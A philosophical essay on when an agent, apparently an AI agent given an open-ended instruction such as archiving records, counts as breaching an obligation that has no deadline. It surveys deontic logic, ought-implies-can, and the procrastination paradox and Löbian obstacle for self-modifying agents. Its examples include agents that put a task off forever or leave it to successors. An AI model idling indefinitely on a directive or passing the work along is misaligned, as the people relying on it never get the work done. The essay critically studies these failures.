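*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* describes three kinds of obligation that are breached in different ways, taking its main examples from an Australian telecommunications code. When a customer complains by phone, the supplier must acknowledge the complaint immediately. This is a punctual obligation, which is in force at a single step, and the supplier breaches it by not complying at that step. When the complaint comes by email, the supplier has two working days to acknowledge it. This is an achievement obligation, which is in force from step n to step m, and the supplier breaches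 it if the required condition holds at none of those steps. A maintenance obligation is also in force from step n to step m, but one step at which the required condition does not hold is enough to breach it.

The last step m matters much more for finding a breach of A than for finding a breach of C. Without it, the manager can still see that the page went down at step 63 and that the agent breached C there. But to find a breach of A, the manager would have to confirm that the records were unarchived at every step, and with no last step that check never ends.

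The code's rule about complaints is also perdurant: it stays in force after a breach, like the duty to pay a traffic fine. In GUCON, an obligation can no longer be enforced after its deadline. Read literally, Akaichi and colleagues' definition of "violated" stops applying if the doctor signs the report two days late, because the record now contains the act. Their algorithm keeps the label, which seems right, since the doctor still missed the deadline.

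A perdurant obligation brings back the original problem in a smaller form. After the two working days, the supplier still has a duty to acknowledge the complaint but no deadline for doing so. If this is all the code provides, a supplier who is a day late and one who is ten years late have each committed exactly one breach. Similarly, an agent told to archive the records by 30 June is in breach on 1 July if it has not done so, but from then on it is in much the same position as an agent that never had a deadline.

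Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, deal with this by linking one rule to another. In their example, a person who drops litter in a plaza breaks the first rule. This activates a second rule, which requires them to pick the litter up within a certain time or pay a fine. The first rule needs no deadline because dropping the litter already violates it. Their logic has separate operators for violating a rule by acting and by failing to act, and only the second refers to a deadline. This matches the difference between D and A.

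Some models of obligation also mishandle repeated deadlines. Mellema and Dignum report that an earlier logic of deadlines could not represent the obligation to pay rent, because it never counted an agent that had performed the required act as being in violation. Akinkunmi and Babalola find a similar fault in a model by King and colleagues, in which an act done before an obligation arose can discharge it unless someone deletes the old record. Under such a model, an agent told to test the backups every month might test them in January and be treated as having met its February obligation too. Mellema and Dignum solve the problem by labelling each violation with the time it occurred and the time the agent's obligation began, so an agent that skips a year of monthly tests commits twelve breaches.

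### Whether the view excuses an agent that never acts

The deadline view has practical advantages. Two people with the same log and clock will reach the same verdict, and the agent can know in advance which day would put it in breach. The check also takes little computation. Akaichi and colleagues increased the number of rules from 5 to 21 and, in a separate test, the size of the record from about 100,000 entries to a million. In both cases, their program's running time rose only in proportion.

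On this view, an agent can hold A for fifty years, do nothing, and never be in breach, though most people would say it had disobeyed. Another problem concerns penalties. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) describes compensatory obligations, which come into force when someone violates another obligation. If the manager tells the agent to archive the records and adds that it must pay for an outside archivist if it fails to, the duty to pay can never take effect, because the agent never counts as having failed.

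Worse, the view can favour agents that do nothing over agents that try. Suppose the manager wants the records archived and never altered afterwards, but sets no deadline for archiving them. An agent that archives them in its first week and alters one file a year later breaches the instruction on the day it alters the file. On this view, an agent that never opens the folder breaches nothing, because no deadline ever passes.

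Even the idea that the idle agent still has its obligation tomorrow requires an assumption. In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a paper on the obligations of autonomous vehicles, an agent ought to do at a given moment whatever it does in all the best histories open to it then. The paper gives a counter-example in which an agent ought to bring something about eventually, doesn't do so now and still could at the next moment, but is no longer under the obligation then. This can happen because the set of best histories can change from one moment to the next. Akaichi and colleagues avoid this by stipulating that an obligation remains active until its deadline, but on a theory without such a rule, an agent might escape an obligation merely by waiting.

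Defenders of the formal view can reply that the instruction is at fault. Taken strictly, "Archive the records" requires only that the agent archive them at some point, so an agent that has not yet done so has not breached it. If the manager wanted more, the specification was incomplete. Kupferman and colleagues think that designers are often in this position, since a system that satisfies a liveness property is often unacceptable to them unless they can bound the wait. Méry and Merz, in *Event Systems and Access Control*, likewise propose treating obligations as liveness properties only "in a first approximation".

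Redefining liveness would not help either. In 1985 Alpern and Schneider allowed that someone might find a better definition. When Dederichs and Weber later called arbitrary liveness properties problematic, Alpern and Schneider responded with several colleagues in *Preserving liveness* (Abadi, Alpern and colleagues, 1991). They accepted the complaint but wrote that "the problem lies in the nature of liveness, not in its definition".

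This reply is persuasive as advice to managers, who should state a limit if they want to be able to enforce one. It is weaker as an account of the instructions people actually give. If the manager's words leave out part of what the manager meant, then F a is not a full translation of A, and it may be possible to breach A even though nobody can breach F a. The formulas do not settle whether context or law can fill in the missing limit.

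The logic also does not fully support the claim that an obligation without a deadline is never violated. If an agent never archives the records, F a is false of its whole endless history, so by the standards of temporal logic the agent has not complied, although no finite record shows it. Akaichi and colleagues' program answers questions only about particular dates, so it cannot represent this kind of failure.

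The view also overlooks that an agent can become unable to comply. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero's line "While there's life there's hope" in their account of liveness, but for A this holds only while the records exist. If a fire destroys them on 4 March, the agent can no longer archive them, and a monitor that takes the fire into account can report that day that the agent will never comply, even though the manager never set a deadline.

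## The view that breach comes only with the last chance to comply

On the last-chance view, an agent breaches A when it loses its final opportunity to archive the 2019 records, for example because the records burn, the agent deletes them, or the manager retires the agent. Until then the agent is not in breach, however long it has waited. This view is consistent with the manager having set no deadline, and it still gives a date of breach in most real cases, since few records and few programs last forever.

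On this view, the breach often comes before the disaster. Suppose that archiving takes six hours and a fire destroys the records at noon on 4 March. An agent that has not started by 6 a.m. cannot finish in time, so it breaches the directive at 6 a.m., when nobody has any reason to notice. The manager can work out the time of the breach only afterwards.

The view also needs an account of when a chance is the last. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, discusses an obligation to visit someone "sooner or later", which has the same form as A. He defines an obligation as becoming violated once the history of the world so far logically entails that it is violated. By that standard even the fire would not put the agent in breach, because it is logically possible for the ashes to reassemble into records. Vranas makes the same point about a key dissolved in acid. Deadlines avoid this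 difficulty, because if midnight passes and someone has not phoned, nothing can make it true that they phoned before midnight. The last-chance view therefore has to rely on what the agent is able to do, not on what is logically possible.

### Where the fault lies if "ought" implies "can"

Relying on ability brings back the principle that "ought" implies "can", under which Goldman's lecturer was no longer obliged on Wednesday to hand out her list. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007), Vranas defends a version that requires both the ability and the opportunity to comply. Before 6 a.m. on 4 March the agent can still archive the records, so it has not breached A. After 6 a.m. it cannot, so it is no longer obliged to. The last-chance view therefore seems to identify when the agent's obligation ends rather than when the agent fails to meet it.

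One of Vranas's own examples resembles the lecturer's. You have promised to attend a wedding in Boston at 4 p.m., but at noon you miss the last flight that could get you there. He holds that you lose the obligation at noon but do not violate it until 4 p.m.

The principle is disputed, and in experiments ordinary people often say that someone still has a moral obligation they cannot fulfil. Vranas defends his position with the case of a borrower who must return a rare book by 9 a.m. but has lost it abroad. At 8:30 the borrower gets a chance to buy the only other copy, which the owner would gladly accept. The borrower then ought to buy that copy and deliver it by 9 a.m., but surely does not have to deliver both copies. So the original obligation must have ended by 8:30, before its deadline. Anyone who rejects this reasoning can say that the borrower's obligation ends at 9 a.m., but A has no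 deadline, so the agent would apparently still have to archive the records decades after they burned.

Vranas opens the same paper with an objection. A student who went to the cinema instead of writing a paper tells the professor at 8:57 that they are no longer obliged to hand it in by 9:00, because they can't. The professor replies that on this principle people could escape unwanted obligations by making themselves unable to fulfil them. Vranas accepts that they sometimes can, since a student who kills the teacher no longer has to turn in a paper to that teacher. But the person usually acquires new obligations to make up for the old one, and is still to blame for making themselves unable to comply. If you miss your flight on purpose at noon, you are to blame because you were obliged not to miss it until just before you did, and your absence from the wedding is a bad consequence of missing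 it.

This answer works well if the agent deletes the records. Just before the deletion, the agent was obliged not to delete them without archiving them first, and it violated that obligation at a definite time. The case is harder if the records are destroyed by a fire that the agent did not cause, because the agent only waited, and A allowed it to wait on each day taken separately.

A defender of the view could still date the fault to 6 a.m. Vranas is concerned with objective obligations, which depend on the facts and not on what the agent has reason to believe. At 6 a.m. the agent could comply only by starting at once, so it objectively ought to have started then, even though it had no way of knowing that. But on this view it makes no difference how long the agent had already waited. An agent that received A at 5 a.m. that day and read its other instructions first would be in breach at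 the same moment as one that had done nothing for ten years. Without the fire, neither would be in breach, though most managers would care more about the ten-year delay than about the fire.

Retirement is different again, because the manager whom the agent was meant to obey takes away its last chance to comply by switching it off. That looks more like release than breach. The instruction may still remain in force. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, imagines a town that bans dogs from its courthouse and makes one person solely responsible for enforcing the ban. If that person dies and the mayor has not yet appointed a replacement, the ban still applies, but nobody is obligated to enforce it. Likewise, A could remain in force between one agent and the next without anyone being in breach of it.

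An instruction can also bind again after what seemed to be the last chance to comply. In Vranas's example of a paralysed soldier, an officer's order to run in tomorrow's marathon creates no obligation at 9 a.m., but if the soldier recovers at 1 p.m. he must run, because the order still stands. If someone finds a copy of the burned records in May, the agent must likewise archive it without any new instruction. A manager who had recorded a breach on 4 March would then have to withdraw that finding, because the agent had another chance after all.

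### When there is always another agent

Suppose the company keeps the records safe forever and replaces its agent every night with a new copy that has the same instruction. There is then no last chance to comply, so on the last-chance view there is never a breach. Each agent may also think it has a good argument for leaving the work to its successors.

Part of that argument is sound. Vranas holds that an obligation ends when the agent can no longer fulfil it, and also when its fulfilment becomes inevitable. If you promise that a terminally ill dog will be dead by midnight, and at noon you give it a fast poison with no antidote, you have nothing more to do. An agent could also say that it had nothing more to do if it actually knew that a successor would archive the records regardless of the agent's own actions.

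Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this reasoning can go wrong, in what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a certain button to get pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. One can treat the agent at each step as a separate agent in an endless line. Each follows the same rule: if you can prove that a later agent will press the button, leave it alone, and otherwise press it. An agent in the line reasons as follows:

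1. The next agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it leaves it alone, it will have proved that a later agent presses the button.
3. What the next agent has proved is true, so a later agent does press the button.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so I can leave it alone.

Every agent can reason in this way, so none of them presses the button.

The third step, in which the agent treats its successor's proofs as reliable, fails. To take this step in general, the agent's theory (the axioms and rules it uses in proofs) would have to prove that whatever the theory proves is true. It would then prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so that it is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem is more directly relevant to the button. By that theorem, if a theory proves "if this claim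 is provable here, it is true", then it also proves the claim itself. So if an agent's theory allows the third step for the claim that a later agent will press the button, the agent has a proof of that claim, whether or not a later agent ever presses it.

An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot take the third step, so it presses the button. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that the same limitation prevents it from approving even obviously safe changes to its own program, because it cannot prove that its successor's reasoning will be reliable. They call this the Löbian obstacle. To avoid both problems, an agent must trust its successors enough to hand over to them, but not so much that it puts things off for ever.

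### Chains in which each theory supports the next

Agents can get round the obstacle if each uses a weaker theory than its predecessor. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series of theories that starts from ZFC, in which each new theory adds the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent with the seventh theory above ZFC can rely on a successor with the sixth, which can rely on one with the fifth, and so on. After seven handovers, the last agent has only ZFC and cannot justify leaving the button to anyone else, so it presses it.

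Designers would prefer a line of agents that never runs out of theories. Whether one exists depends on what each theory has to prove about the next. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of theories that extend ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next is sound, meaning that everything the next one proves is true, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "numbers" larger than all of them. In such a model, "the button gets pressed on day n" can be true for some n even though nobody presses it on any ordinary day. The agents' theories can therefore be free of contradiction and still be wrong about the button.

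Weaker forms of trust do not have this drawback. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein) constructs an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for an agent whose goal is a safety property, such as never letting the page go down. If the goal fails, a finite calculation can show the failure, so a consistent theory cannot prove that the goal holds. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) sets out how far such sequences can go. A theory is 1-consistent if it is right whenever it proves that something checkable happens at some time. It is 2-consistent if it is also right whenever it proves that something holds permanently from some time on.

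| What each theory proves about the next | Example of a claim this covers | Can the chain be endless, with every theory as reliable as the one before it proves? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | The page never goes down | Yes |
| It is 1-consistent | The button gets pressed at some time | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | The smoker eventually stops for good | Not if a program can list the chain |
| It is sound | Any claim of arithmetic | No |

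The second row shows that an endless line of agents need not end in the paradox. If all the theories are 1-consistent, and a finite calculation can show whether a given agent presses the button, then the agents cannot all hold proofs that a later one will press it while none does, because they would then have proved something false. But Łełyk and Walsh note that the known ways of producing descending chains of consistent theories generally involve self-reference or other ad hoc tricks. If a program can list the chain, ordinary arithmetic also cannot prove that every theory in it proves the next one consistent, even if each of them does.

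*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems written after a later workshop, reports which proposed designs fall into the paradox. An agent built on Marcello's Waterfall relies on its successor to reach the goal, and so puts it off forever. Two other designs, the consistency waterfall and model polymorphism, avoid both the paradox and the Löbian obstacle. The waterfall designs still require the agent to modify itself at every step, so none of these designs is quite what a designer wants.

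### Probabilities in place of proofs

The paradox does not depend on formal proof, since it can be restated with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if that program consults the oracle. Let P(i) be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i must press the button if P(i + 1) is less than 1. Otherwise, it may press or not.

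If P(i) were less than 1 for some agent i, P(i + 1) would also be less than 1, because the agents from i + 1 onwards are only some of those from i onwards. But then agent i would have to press the button, which would make P(i) equal to 1. So the oracle must answer 1 for every agent. Those answers are consistent even if nobody presses the button, because each depends only on the next one. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system of Christiano and colleagues, which also replaces proofs with probabilities, has almost the same flaw.

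A common reply is that the reasoning resembles an induction with no base case. Each agent shows that the button gets pressed if its successor's claim is right, but no claim in the line rests on an actual press. The remedy is to make the chain well-founded, meaning that every series of handovers must end. For example, the first agent could choose a whole number, however large, and each handover would have to come with a smaller one. The agent that receives zero would have to press the button. A commenter on *Vingean Reflection* similarly argues that for every decision, some particular version of the agent must have done the verification work "rather than passing the buck".

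Making the agents care about delay would also work. Suppose pressing the button now is worth 1, and each step of delay multiplies that value by d, which is slightly less than 1. An agent that leaves the button alone can expect only d times what its successor expects. If nobody ever presses, the first agent's expectation is at most dᵏ for every number of steps k, so it must be zero. An agent that expects nothing from waiting will press the button. With d equal to 1, each agent can expect the full value from its successor even if nobody ever presses. However, discounting changes the goal, since the original agent did not care when the button got pressed. Similarly, an agent that discounts delay in carrying out A has added a preference that the manager did not state.

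### When waiting really does pay

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) describes another puzzle about delay, in which an agent faces an endless series of choices. At each step the agent can either produce value, which ends the series, or postpone. It can produce one unit at the first step, two at the second, three at the third, and so on. Postponing always makes more value available, so an agent that always chooses the option with the most potential value never produces any, even though all its beliefs are true.

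Pressing the button, by contrast, is equally good on any day, and the mistake is the false belief that somebody else will press it. In the growing series, the agent can be right about everything at every step and still end up with nothing, because whichever day it might choose to stop, the next would be better.

Accepting a result that is good enough only partly solves the problem. If five units are enough, the agent may stop at the fifth step, but it may also postpone, since more will be available later. The encyclopedia proposes judging whole strategies rather than single acts. Each strategy is either to stop at a particular step or never to stop. If five units are enough, every strategy that stops at the fifth step or later is permissible, but never stopping is not. The encyclopedia adds that this raises the larger question of whether the morality of an act depends on its own consequences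 or on those of following a rule.

An agent holding A might be in this position if the price of storage halved every week for ever. Archiving would always be cheaper the following week, so no week would be best. But after ten weeks the agent would have saved 99.9% of the original price and could gain almost nothing by waiting longer. A plan to archive in week 10 is therefore clearly good, while an agent that waited for the price to stop falling would never archive.

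Judging strategies also helps with the button and with A in its original form. Every plan to archive on a particular day complies, and only the plan "never archive" fails. The fault then lies in the agent's plan, not in what it does on any particular day. As with promptness, the manager has to look for the fault in the agent's program, because after 500 idle days the log is the same whether the plan was "archive on day 501" or "never archive".

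### Whether a finite life removes the puzzle

Real agents do not form endless lines. How much this helps depends on whether the agent and its manager know when the line will end.

Suppose everyone knows that the company will shut the agent down at the end of day 100 and will not replace it. That day then acts as a deadline, even though the manager never wrote one into the instruction. On day 100, an agent that follows the button rule cannot prove that anyone will archive the records later, so it archives them, with no time to spare. On day 99 it can prove that it will archive them the next day, so it waits, and it waits on every earlier day for the same reason. The growing series also now has a best day, which is the last. The manager can say from the start that the agent will have breached A if it has not archived the records by the end of day 100. If the work takes six hours and the day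 ends at midnight, the manager can also say that the agent must start by 6 p.m.

Suppose instead that each day ends with a 1% chance that the manager retires the agent for good. An agent that waits only if it can prove that the work will get done later must archive the records today, because today may be its last day. So an uncertain end removes the paradox for such an agent.

A 1% daily chance of retirement does not remove the problem for an agent that accepts small risks. If the agent puts the work off until tomorrow, it still has a 99% chance of complying, and it may accept the 1% risk in exchange for a free afternoon. If it is still running tomorrow, the same reasoning justifies another delay, because its chance of retirement does not depend on how long it has been running. Yet an agent that waits every day has no chance of complying. The 1% figure was correct only if the agent would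 archive the records the next day, and an agent that follows this rule will not.

An agent that plans to wait 30 days has to avoid being retired on each of those days, so its chance of complying is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The chance falls to about 50% for a wait of 69 days and to under 3% for a wait of a year.

Many agents have no fixed plan and simply get round to things on some days and not on others. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of archiving the records on any given day and, if it has not done so, a 1% chance of retirement that evening. Let q be its chance of complying in the end. It archives the records today with probability 0.05. Otherwise, with probability 0.95 × 0.99, it reaches tomorrow in the same position as today. So

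q = 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.99)q,

which gives q = 0.05 / 0.0595, or about 84%. Without retirement, any fixed daily chance above zero would be enough, but with retirement its size matters a great deal. An agent that has a 50% chance of acting each day complies about 99% of the time, and one with a 1% chance complies about half the time. The 0.0000001 chance that was enough for an immortal agent to comply with B would give a mortal one about a 1 in 100,000 chance of complying with A.

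On the last-chance view, whether an agent is in breach also depends a good deal on luck. With these figures, if a thousand agents each plan to archive the records after 30 days, about 740 will do so, and the manager will retire the other 260 or so first. The view counts the 740 as compliant and the 260 as in breach, even though they all followed the same plan for as long as they ran and differed only in when the manager retired them.

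When the end is unknown, the manager cannot say in advance which day the agent will be in breach. But on day 1 the manager can estimate the plan's risk, for instance that waiting 30 days carries a 26% risk of never archiving the records, and reject the plan if that is too high. That judgement does not depend on which agents happen to survive, but the manager must still decide how much risk is acceptable, and A gives no more guidance on that than on how long a delay is too long.

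## The view that breach belongs to a stretch of time, not a moment

An agent that leaves the 2019 records untouched for ten years seems to have disobeyed A, even if the records are safe and it could still archive them tomorrow. Neither the deadline view nor the last-chance view can explain this. Another view is that the agent breached A over the ten years but not on any single day within them. The best-developed support for this view is in *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's summary of his 2020 book on rationality. Five other philosophers criticised the book in the same journal issue, and he replied to them.

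### Actions with gaps and ends without exact limits

The theory concerns instrumental rationality, which means pursuing one's ends efficiently and coherently, whatever they are. Many theories of it start from whether a choice at an instant best satisfies the agent's preferences. Tenenbaum starts from actions that take time, such as baking a cake. A baker turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. She is baking a cake the whole time, although the cat and the radio contribute nothing to it. The action has gaps, but her end still limits what she can do in them, so she has to say no if a friend asks for help moving house.

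She also can't listen to the radio for too long, or the whipped eggs will turn to mush. But her end is indeterminate, because it doesn't specify exactly how good the cake must be or how late it can be ready. So there is plausibly no exact moment at which one more millisecond of radio would prevent her from making an acceptable cake. Suppose she always prefers to listen a little longer. No single millisecond makes any difference to the cake, but if she follows her preference every time, she never bakes it.

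Tenenbaum concludes that a rational agent may go against what it most prefers at the moment for the sake of an indeterminate end, and that it must sometimes do so. The baker may switch off the radio at any of many moments, as long as she does so early enough. Requiring her to stop at an exact moment would be arbitrary, and requiring her to keep listening for as long as she prefers to would ruin the cake.

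This leads to what Tenenbaum calls the nonsupervenience thesis, that an agent's rationality at each moment of an interval does not settle whether it was rational over the whole interval. The baker who never switches off the radio is rational at every moment but irrational over the afternoon. Arntzenius and colleagues refused to accept this about Fred's infinite series of choices, whereas Tenenbaum thinks it is true of ordinary afternoons like the baker's.

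### The self-torturer

Tenenbaum argues that there need not be a last moment at which the baker can stop, even one she doesn't know about. His main argument uses a puzzle that Warren Quinn published in 1990, which *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, by Portmore, quotes at length. The self-torturer agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and she cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week she may try out different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. She can then either stay there or move up one setting for a payment ($100,000 in Tenenbaum's version). She can never move down.

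1. At every setting, the next one feels the same and pays $100,000, so she prefers to move up.
2. If she acts on this preference every week, she reaches setting 1,000 after about 19 years, with $100 million.
3. By then she is in such agony that she would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

Her preferences are circular, so no setting is best. Portmore finds the same pattern in a smoker who always prefers to quit after one more cigarette but would rather quit now than never.

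According to Tenenbaum, decision theory has to identify a last setting at which the self-torturer may stop. Suppose it is 300, and that someone else has a bad back that already hurts as much as that setting. A researcher offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain to the level of setting 301. She can't feel the difference and would like a new kitchen, so it can hardly be irrational to accept. Yet on the decision-theoretic view, the same trade is irrational for the self-torturer. The problem therefore can't lie in the step from 300 to 301 taken alone. For the self-torturer, that step belongs to a series that threatens her goal of living a fairly pain-free life.

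A similar point applies to A. If a customer has an emergency on day 1,000, the agent can surely leave the records for another day, and the same is true of day 1,001. But it can't treat every day this way. Portmore disagrees about where the fault lies. He argues that at certain settings the self-torturer could move up only by responding inappropriately to her reasons, so moving up is not what she ought to do there. A similar account of A would place the fault on particular days.

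### Carrying the theory over to a directive

Tenenbaum's thesis is about whether agents are rational in pursuing their own ends. He does not extend it to whether an agent has breached someone else's directive. He does, however, use orders to explain ends. In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, replying to his critics, Tenenbaum (2023) likens our ends to a leader whose orders we follow by taking sufficient means.

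On the extended view, the agent may put other work aside on any day to archive the records, and it must do so before too long. If it plainly has not, it has breached A over the period. The three conflicting claims about A are then all nearly right. A binds the agent, and the agent can breach it, but over a stretch of time rather than at a moment.

Tenenbaum thinks instrumental rationality always permits people to abandon an end. In one of his examples, a coward sets out to find the Holy Grail, hears about a deadly rabbit on the path and decides that she never needed the Grail anyway. He thinks she has a defective will but has not acted irrationally. An agent can't abandon a directive like A in this way, because only the manager can release the agent from it.

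This weakens some objections to the theory when it is applied to directives. Tenenbaum reports that Matthias Haase doubts procrastinators are always irrational, since they may be pursuing some other end without realising it. Tenenbaum replies that this is implausible for someone who potters about with a grant proposal and never finishes it. Under A the question doesn't matter, because an agent that spent ten years renaming folders still hasn't archived them.

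Brunero objects in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* that the theory covers only actions that are already under way. A swimmer may intend to race tomorrow and know that she must register online, but never do anything about it. She seems irrational, yet she has not begun to pursue anything. Tenenbaum can treat her intention as an action with a gap at the start. Brunero replies that there is no gap if nothing comes after it, just as there is no hole once the doughnut has been eaten. A directive avoids the problem because the manager's words create the requirement whether or not the agent ever starts.

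Another dispute, over when trying is enough, matters more for directives. Tenenbaum holds that people who know of no sure way to achieve something can only try to achieve it, which is a different action. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, objects that someone can aim to write a successful book, and not merely to try, while doubting that she will manage it. Brunero worries that Tenenbaum's view excuses too much. He imagines the head of a philosophy department who could secure a new post by collecting some paperwork from the mathematics building, but who has a phobia of the building and lobbies the dean instead. On Tenenbaum's account, she seems to need only to try to secure the post. With a directive, the manager should decide whether trying is enough. In an example of Tenenbaum's, a leader orders him to get a post from his dean, he replies that he may not be able to, and the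 leader changes the order to "try your best". An agent that doubts it can archive the records should likewise tell the manager rather than quietly settle for an attempt.

### How long is too long, and how much is enough

How long the agent may leave A depends on why the manager wants the records archived. Suppose the old files slow down a shared drive that the staff use every day. An afternoon's delay is plainly acceptable, but ten years is plainly too long. Somewhere in between, perhaps after several months, people who know all the facts would hesitate or disagree about whether the agent had waited too long. If the manager did not mind when the agent archived the records, even a ten-year delay would not be a breach.

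F is indeterminate about how much the agent must do, as well as when. Correcting one typo in a year is plainly too little, and rewriting every out-of-date page within a month is plainly enough. The theory offers some guidance between these extremes, because some ways of achieving most ends are better than others. In Tenenbaum's example, a builder should prefer bricks to straw if nothing else is at stake, even if a straw house would be acceptable. Similarly, an agent choosing between two equally quick edits should make the one that helps readers more.

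Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, wants a stricter standard. If the self-torturer would be merely satisfied at setting 0 but things would be great for her at setting 20, she should not stop at 0. Andreou thinks that when no option is best, a rational agent must choose one that falls squarely in the highest category available, whether that is "great" or only "bad". Tenenbaum accepts such categories within a single end but doubts that they exist for a choice that involves several ends at once. Under F, the corresponding question is whether satisfactory documentation is enough when the agent could make it excellent by neglecting refund requests, and the manager's priorities have to settle it.

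The borderline cases create a difficulty of their own:

- On day 1 the agent has not breached A.
- If it has not breached A by one day, it has not breached it by the next.
- So it has not breached A by day 3,650.

Anyone who thinks ten years is too long must reject the second claim for at least one day. Some philosophers think that vague words have exact limits nobody can know, and others think that they have no exact limits. Tenenbaum allows for both views, and says in a footnote that if there is an exact last moment, he has no way of knowing it. If "too long" has an exact limit, A is breached on a particular day after all, and the view becomes a version of the deadline view with a deadline nobody can discover. If there is no exact limit, the safety and liveness definitions do not apply to A as the manager meant it, because they assume that every possible history either complies or does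 not.

Tenenbaum also argues that the self-torturer's predicament does not depend on vagueness, since repeated gambles can produce the same structure. The agent with a 1% daily chance of retirement is in a similar position, because each delay is a small gamble.

### Whether duties can leave this much room

Moral philosophers have long discussed duties with a similar structure, which they call imperfect duties. Beneficence is the standard example. People must help others, but they seem to have some latitude over whom to help, how much and when. Someone who never helps anybody has failed in this duty, though it would be hard to say on which day they failed.

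Kant wrote that such a duty leaves "a latitude for doing more or less", but interpreters disagree about what he meant. On the rigorist reading, which Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld defend, one must help at every opportunity unless another duty prevents it. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, argues that people may sometimes decline for the sake of their own interests. Kant's argument rules out a policy of never helping, and someone can decline once without adopting that policy.

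If the rigorists are right, the first unjustified refusal to help is already a breach of beneficence, so beneficence is a poor model for a breach that has no date. A rigorist reading of A would require the agent to archive the records on the first day its other instructions left it time. Some managers mean this, but one who says "when you get round to it" does not.

Schroeder (2013), in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, challenges this idea. He holds that a duty "allows for neither discretion nor vagueness", because an action is either required or not. For any sum of money, either someone may give less than that to charity or they may not. If they may always give less, they have no duty to give. If not, the largest sum they may not go below is exactly what they must give. Applied to A, the argument would show that there is either a longest permissible delay, which is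 a deadline, or no duty at all. But it assumes that every sum and every delay is either definitely permissible or definitely not, which anyone who accepts borderline cases will deny.

Schroeder suggests that groups hold imperfect duties. In one of his examples, a piano trio promises to paint David's house in return for rehearsing there. One member falls ill, and David comes home to find the house two-thirds painted. The other two can't satisfy him by pointing out that they each did a third, because the trio as a whole owes him a painted house. Schroeder also describes a board of three directors who all agree that the company must make at least one of three cuts. Each director supports a different cut, so a majority rejects each one. The board's majority verdicts are therefore inconsistent, even though each director's views are consistent.

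The days on which an agent holds A are rather like those directors. Each day the agent defensibly thinks that it should archive the records but not today, and together these views mean that the records are never archived. The comparison also helps with the nightly replacements behind the procrastination paradox. No copy holds A for more than a day, so perhaps no copy breaches it, but the manager can complain about the whole line of agents, as David complains about the trio.

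In *When Am I Done Being Good?*, Kieran Setiya proposes that perfect duties concern projects one can complete, such as keeping a particular promise, whereas imperfect duties concern activities with no point of completion, such as helping those in need. He argues that latitude can't be what makes a duty imperfect, since even a duty to tell the truth leaves open which words to use and how loudly to say them.

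By this test A is like a perfect duty, because the agent is finished once it has archived the records. F could be either kind. If the manager wants a better set of pages, the agent can finish, but if the manager wants someone to look after the documentation, it can't. The agent can still breach F in the second case. Setiya observes that people fail at such activities by doing them badly, not by failing to reach an end point, and a manager can judge how well an agent has looked after the documentation over a given period.

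### Whether the theory tells an agent what to do today

*The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections* (Mayr 2023) raises the most serious objection for anyone who has to follow A. Suppose someone wants to read *War and Peace* on a beach holiday, but at every moment he would rather swim. Tenenbaum's theory permits him to do either. Reason often leaves a choice open, as it does between a cappuccino and a latte, but there it at least requires one or the other. Here the theory seems to place no constraint on what he does at any given moment, although he can finish the book only by reading at some moments.

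Tenenbaum replies that instrumental rationality can give no more guidance than "Do it enough times." He compares the reader to a skydiver at the open door of a plane. She may take some time to collect herself, but if she takes too long, the plane will have to turn back for other customers. No theory could specify the exact moment to bend her legs, so the only instruction she can be given is to do it "soon enough."

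The reply is convincing for the skydiver, who has a few minutes and a guide standing next to her, but less so for an agent that may have years and that nobody is watching. Tenenbaum accepts that over longer periods people often need what he calls intermediate policies, such as reading ten pages before breakfast.

Mayr's second complaint is that an agent may be able to tell only in hindsight whether it was complying. In Tenenbaum's example, a writer spends too much time watching football, then adopts some working rules and finishes a decent book. Tenenbaum considers the writer rational throughout, since he wrote the book and not by luck. Mayr thinks the writer was irrational at first and then corrected himself. Similarly, two agents might both ignore A for six months. One archives the records in the seventh month, which is soon enough, and the other never does. On Tenenbaum's account, the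 first six months are part of a breach only for the second agent, although both agents' logs for those months are the same.

Mayr suggests that an agent is irrational for as long as it cannot expect to do what is needed later. He knows he always puts off reading novels, so he should not count on reading next week, even though a broken leg might keep him out of the sea and give him time to finish. Under this standard, both agents may have been at fault in the first six months, if neither had grounds to think it would change. The standard is more useful to a manager than Tenenbaum's because it can be applied without waiting to see what happens.

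Tenenbaum partly accepts this. He says that people who expect a bad pattern to continue must adopt stricter policies and plan around their own future conduct as they would around a forecast of rain. But he is uneasy about people who predict their own failures too readily, such as a would-be skydiver who never books a jump because she has decided she is a coward.

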